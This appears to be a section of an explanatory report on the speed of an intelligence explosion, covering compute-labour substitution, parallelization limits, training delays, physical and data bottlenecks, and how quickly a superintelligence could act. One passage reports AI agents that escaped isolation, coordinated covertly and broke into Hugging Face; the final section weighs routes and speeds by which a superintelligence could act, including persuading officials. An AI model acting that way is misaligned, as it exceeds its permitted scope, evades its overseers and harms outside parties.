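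They tried two versions of the model. When they measured compute by the total number of calculations, σ was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace compute. When they measured it by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

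The same purchases can give opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers' pay doubles, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. Over the same period, its largest model comes to need 1,000 times as much compute, so an experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much.

| | Measured in calculations | Measured in large experiments |
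|---|---|---|
| Price relative to pay | a twentieth of what it was | 50 times as high |
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | a tenth of what it was |
| Implied σ | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In both columns, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. It appears to be taking advantage of low prices when compute is measured in calculations, but paying more and more for something it can't do without when compute is measured in large experiments.

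This choice determines whether a software explosion is plausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. More efficient software doesn't help in the second version of the model, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models equally. If the largest models keep using all the compute available to them, the company still can't run more experiments at that scale.

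Better researchers might escape this limit by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number x. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, x is 1,000, and they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed x doesn't change the conclusion, however large it is, but an x that kept rising as AI got smarter could remove the limit. Greenblatt and his critic disagreed about something close to this in the discussion of SlowCorp.

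Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues have since objected to this type of model. A single formula for combining labour and compute has to assume how much extra intelligence helps research and how AI researchers differ from human ones, and we understand neither well. They prefer to measure directly how much research speeds up when AI improves. The objection seems right, because companies' purchases up to 2024 show what human researchers needed, and none of those companies ever had a thousand times more researchers without more chips.

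The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the ratio changed over time, the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

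Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A shortage of compute for training could also limit progress, even if experiments didn't. Some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. AI researchers could keep producing better designs, but a company would need more chips before it could benefit from them.

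### How many researchers the work can use

After full automation, a company could have millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

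Trammell doubts that adding researchers can speed up research without limit. In the equation, he replaces the number of researchers with the number the company can usefully employ at once, whenever that is smaller. This second number depends on the company's current tools for dividing and combining work, which he calls parallelization technology. He gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but its tools can coordinate only 2 million, the other 18 million add nothing until the tools improve.

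Better tools are themselves a product of research, so the ceiling can rise as AI progresses. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly it rises:

| How quickly the ceiling rises | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | An explosion, as in the usual model |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself | An explosion, but a slower one |
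| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, human research has rarely reached the maximum rate of technological progress, so past growth rates are weak evidence of what that maximum is.

Part of the ceiling comes from what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. In a training run, each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the last one. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still has to go through its steps in order. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time those steps take.

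A company can't avoid the problem by trying every option at once, either. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers have to try some options, learn from the results and then choose the next ones, which takes time.

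Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Larger and larger groups of AI agents might each get a fixed time to make NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changes.

The result might not apply to larger projects. NanoGPT experiments are small and have a clear score, so agents can probably divide that work more easily than the work of designing a leading model. It would still be better evidence than the current guesses.

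In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam finds that extra agents help a company get through many problems faster, but that their ability to solve harder problems levels off very quickly. A million agents could therefore clear a long list of small improvements without finding the new idea that AI progress might depend on. Naam admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

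### Delays that stay the same length

A better AI can't join the research until it has been trained, which can take three months or more. That delay matters little while software takes 4.5 months to double in quality, but in the 17-month calculation the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. After eight months, software would be doubling in quality faster than a three-month training run could finish, so the AI researchers at work would fall further and further behind the best available designs.

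*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time from one generation of AI to the next. It shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months, a year brings only four finite improvements, which add up to a finite improvement.

Li and colleagues work out how fast progress could be with a fixed delay D. They change the equation so that research labour depends on the software of D months ago:

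growth rate of A(t) = c × A(t)^(−β) × A(t − D)^λ.

The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on current software. During any period of length D, all the AI researchers at work come from software that existed before the period began. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that period. The same is true of every later period, so any fixed delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time, no matter how large r is.

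Progress can still be extremely fast. If we write software quality as 10ⁿ times its starting level, ordinary exponential growth adds the same amount to n every year. With a fixed delay and r above 1, n is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. For r = 1.5 and D = 3 months, there are four such periods in a year, and n grows by a factor of

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.

Once growth has settled into this pattern, software that is 10 times as good as at the start would be about 100,000 times as good a year later. After another year it would be about 10²⁵ times as good, but physical limits or a shortage of something else would stop growth far below that level. With a delay of a year, n would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the same software would be about 32 times as good as at the start after one year and about 180 times as good after two.

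In practice, the length of the delay matters much more than whether growth is infinite in theory. The result describes the long run, so we can't use it to estimate how soon this growth would begin. Li and colleagues also note that it doesn't apply to systems in which some improvements take effect immediately.

A company can keep improving a model after its main training run, for example by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better tools. Programmers can also make the same model run on fewer chips, so the company can put more AI researchers to work the same day. These improvements could keep progress accelerating between training runs, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go. Eventually, any large further improvement may require a new model.

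More efficient training can shorten the delay. If training became four times as efficient, a company could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get a better model. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 forecast that the longest runs would stop getting longer by around 2027. This implies that runs were still getting longer when the forecast was made, so companies had apparently been choosing better models over shorter runs. A company whose AI researchers improved with every new model would have more reason to choose shorter runs.

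## Physical processes and how quickly a superintelligence could act

Companies can shorten their training runs more easily than they can speed up biological processes. In good conditions the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Turning one cell into a billion takes 30 doublings, which is about ten hours for the bacterium and about a month for the human cell. Smarter researchers can't make the cells divide much faster, but they can skip the first ten doublings by starting with a thousand frozen cells.

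### How long physical steps take

| Step | Usual duration |
|---|---|
| Raising a mouse, from conception to breeding age | 9–11 weeks |
| Long-term toxicity study in rats | 6 months |
| Study of whether a drug causes cancer in rats | 2 years |
| Clinical trials of a drug, phases 1, 2 and 3 | 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years (medians) |
| Making and packaging an advanced chip | 5–6 months |
| Building a chip factory | 2–3 years |
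| Building a gigawatt data centre | 1–4 years |
| Waiting for a large gas turbine ordered in 2026 | about 4 years |

Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) calculated the trial medians, and the chip-making time comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association. The data-centre range comes from Epoch AI and covers sites that companies planned to bring to a gigawatt from 2026 onwards. In January 2026 C. C. Wei, chief executive of the chip maker TSMC, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend over $50 billion that year, but he expected the spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

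A cancer study in rats takes two years because that is roughly how long a rat lives, but a buyer waits four years for a gas turbine mainly because other buyers ordered first. In January 2026, the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year. A rich enough company could buy another buyer's place in the queue, but that buyer would then wait longer.

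Companies can also avoid some construction. In 2024, xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in an empty factory in Memphis and brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The company says the build took 122 days.

### A vaccine in 343 days

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020. Within three days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

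| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10–13 January | 3 | 1% |
| Making and testing the first batch, and getting permission for a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Main trial | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

If a superintelligence had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it three days sooner. It could have saved more time before the epidemic, because the quick design depended on years of earlier research. For example, the vaccine imitates a protein from the virus, and by 2017 scientists studying a related virus had found how to hold that kind of protein in the right shape.

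Moderna made the first batch in 25 days and then had to test it. The standard test for contamination takes 14 days because it involves waiting to see whether any microbes grow. Faster tests exist, so a superintelligence might have shortened this stage by several weeks.

The early trials took much longer than the biology required. Volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and their immune response was clear about two weeks after the second, so testing one group took about six weeks. The researchers spent the rest of the 133 days comparing doses, checking safety, and preparing the main trial. An AI that could reliably predict the right dose would have let them start the main trial almost at once, but regulators would have had to accept the risk of giving a barely tested vaccine to more volunteers.

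In the main trial, about 15,000 people received the vaccine and as many received a placebo. By the final count, 11 people in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group had fallen ill, so the vaccine prevented about

1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

of cases. The researchers had to wait for people to catch the disease in daily life. In the placebo group, this happened at a rate of 56.5 cases per 1,000 people per year, or a little over two cases a day among 15,000 people. With 85,000 people in each group, the same number of cases would have taken two weeks instead of about 80 days.

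Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would also have produced results quickly, but mostly for young, healthy people, who were least at risk. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last injection. It could have set a shorter wait, but it had a biological reason for this one, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

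The review was short, but it included a wait for a meeting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the similar Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. The FDA held its key meeting on that vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Britain authorised the vaccine nine days before the United States did.

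If the main trial had begun as soon as the first batch was ready and had been large enough to finish two weeks after everyone was protected, it would have taken 28 + 14 + 14 = 56 days. With 25 days for manufacture and a few for review, the vaccine would have been ready in about 12 weeks instead of 49. Amodei thinks such vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine, which fits this estimate if he is counting from the first injection.

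The estimate is generous, because Moderna would have needed doses for 85,000 people within weeks of designing the vaccine. A faster schedule would require an AI to predict how people would react to a vaccine so well that regulators accepted the prediction in place of a trial. Human experts are far from this, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. A two-month trial also cannot directly show whether protection lasts a year.

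Authorising a vaccine also doesn't protect people until they receive it. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy themselves and spread unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. A year after the first authorisations, only about half the world's population had received a full course of a COVID-19 vaccine.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

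Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence, because an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
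| Lack of data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can |
| Human institutions | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy |

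He still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Many of these are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and they often come later than they could have. Biologists have known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

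This is decent evidence that better thinking would help, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. We notice overlooked ideas only when they eventually work, which leaves out the many that looked just as promising but would have wasted years in the laboratory. Amodei calls his number a guess, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in people believing it.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. These views are consistent if some chains of experiments take several years regardless of who runs them, but an AI could run a great many chains at the same time. The fixed delay would then limit progress a lot in the first year and much less by the tenth.

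### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a similar pace for technology as a whole. They use the growth equation that economists apply to human research, with λ, the parallelization exponent, set to 0.75. To produce a century of progress in a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human research effort, or about ten million-fold over the decade. According to the equation, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

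The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. In a footnote they split research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

If P stays fixed, making research ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, rather than about 22 times. Even 80 times is small compared with a factor of ten million.

But this formula has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5, with the same starting shares and P still fixed, effort couldn't exceed 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times its present level. Research would then go at most 3.3^0.75 ≈ 2.5 times as fast, however many AI researchers there were. Nobody has measured σ for science as a whole, so we can't conclude from the formula that physical work would be a minor limit.

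MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic formula, based on a suggestion from Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Multiplying research effort by ten million then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before accounting for problems getting harder. They concede that the case is no longer clear with this formula.

They also give arguments that don't depend on any formula. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Robots could run more experiments in parallel. And average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine hardly advanced, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. That last argument works for average progress but doesn't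 show that medical treatments would arrive sooner. Amodei's prediction is harder to fulfil because it requires fast progress in biology itself.

People would have trouble keeping up with a tenfold acceleration of technology, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Genewein and colleagues hypothesise that AI might improve only as fast as physical experiments allow, a limit they call the "Embodied Bottleneck". Today's AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and it may not be able to form new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If superintelligence needs new concepts, AI would have to check them against the physical world. They leave open whether this would stop AI progress, slow it,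 or hardly matter.

AI researchers as a group expected slower change than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked how likely explosive technological progress would be once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within 30. The survey took place before most of the advances in AI agents, so opinions may have changed.

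### Whether AI can learn the rest of the world's work

AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that can cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. In his view, an AI gets good at most things only by practising them, and practice requires contact with the real world.

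The internet holds a huge number of finished programs, but for most other jobs it holds mainly descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a model that needs only a hundredth of the usual data can't learn from data that don't exist. He doubts that simulations can supply what is missing, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it has never seen done. Some facts, such as whether customers will buy a product, don't exist until someone offers it to them. Even in programming, scores can be misleading. Reed says that on one well-known test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

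Tom Davidson replies to this kind of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that trained models transfer badly to new tasks but argues that methods of learning transfer well. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero works for both. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use them to learn physics. Davidson expects AI researchers inside a data centre to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. AI could then learn the world's jobs from a modest amount of data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job in four months.

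Davidson thinks data problems would slow an intelligence explosion, but he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion. Companies might refuse to share their records, but he expects most would agree if the AI trained on a company's records worked only for that company. In November, he was still arguing in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that data wouldn't stop an explosion.

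Reed expects much more difficulty. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he imagines every TSMC employee wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects the AI company would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such setbacks would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, also says the work depends on scarce experts and rushing it produces "slop".

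Both sides accept that AI would need some real-world data, but they disagree mainly about whether collecting and using it would take months or years. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people for four months would provide 300 years of work but no record longer than four months. That hardly matters for jobs such as bookkeeping, where mistakes are soon found. In drug development, the recordings would show how people choose a drug candidate but not whether the choice turned out well five years later. Old records could supply some of the missing long-term data. His timetable seems plausible for work with quick feedback and too optimistic for the rest.

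### How quickly a superintelligence could act

How quickly a superintelligence could act depends on what it is trying to do. The table is based on the assumption that it can already think much faster than people and starts with today's equipment.

| Domain | Slowest necessary step | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | Running and testing the program | minutes to days |
| Persuasion and markets | People reading or listening, and then deciding | minutes for one person, days to years for an institution |
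| Laboratory science | Living things growing or responding | days for cells, months for animals, two months to many years for people |
| Industry | Building factories and power supply | one to four years |

#### Software and networks

Programs can spread within minutes. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Chan and colleagues expect both cyberattack and cyberdefence to move at the speed of AI, but defence can do so only if owners let software install fixes without waiting for a person.

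An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can act much faster than their developer identifies what they have done. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation on security tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July but realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

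#### Persuasion and markets

An AI could talk to millions of people at once, but each of them would still read and listen at human speed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI model discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed in them. Conversations of about eight minutes reduced their belief by roughly 20% for at least two months. Computers trade in far less than a thousandth of a second. Frightened people can also move money quickly. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which closed the next morning.

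Institutions are slower by design. Parliaments hold several readings of a bill, courts give each side time to reply, and elections can be years apart. A superintelligence that needed a new law would normally wait months, but it might need only an afternoon if it could achieve the same thing by persuading one official.

#### Laboratory science

A superintelligence could probably test a new enzyme in a week or two, because it could order the DNA and have bacteria produce the protein. Testing a medicine in people would take at least two months, as in the vaccine example, and testing a drug against ageing might take decades unless researchers found an early sign that it worked. Amodei assumes that the AI respects the law and doesn't harm people. An AI without those scruples could skip the trials, so it could cause harm sooner than a careful AI could help people.

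#### Industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that high-tech factories and power plants take one to three years to build, ignoring permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. They imagine automated factories that double in number every two years if all of them only build more factories. If three-quarters of them do so, their number doubles every two and a half years.

Robots might multiply faster. Suppose a $100,000 robot works around the clock and does five times the work of an employee who earns $50,000 a year. After running costs, it would pay for itself in about six months. This is only a financial estimate, and someone would still have to build enough robot factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that very fast growth is physically possible, but not that anyone could build robots that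 grow that fast.

### Ways around the slow steps

These durations apply to particular ways of reaching a goal, and a superintelligence could look for another way. Any plan takes at least as long as its longest chain of unavoidable steps, but an AI with several possible plans only has to wait for the fastest. For example, an AI that wanted more computing power could rent existing chips or write more efficient software instead of building a factory. People have also found other ways to reach a goal, as Oppenheimer did when he obtained enriched uranium by an unexpected route at Los Alamos.

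A similar case in medicine was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used since around 1960. Nobody had to design it, show that it was basically safe, or build a factory for it. A British trial called RECOVERY began treating COVID-19 patients in March 2020, and results announced in June showed that the drug reduced deaths among people on ventilators by about a third. Using an existing drug avoided almost every slow step except the trial, which still took three months. The researchers couldn't safely skip the trial, because a drug that doctors expect to work may not. Many had expected the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to help COVID-19 patients, and the same trial found that it didn't.

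The argument is well supported when the alternative route uses things that already exist, such as approved drugs, rented computers or people willing to work for pay. It becomes speculative when the route depends on technology that nobody has built, such as a simulation of the human body accurate enough to replace clinical trials, or the tiny self-assembling machines in Yudkowsky's story. Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, but not how quickly an AI could invent new kinds.

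A superintelligence could learn a lot from few observations, but it would probably have to make some parts, test them, and correct its design. Nobody knows how many rounds of this it would need. If each round took a week, three rounds would take less than a month and fifty would take about a year.
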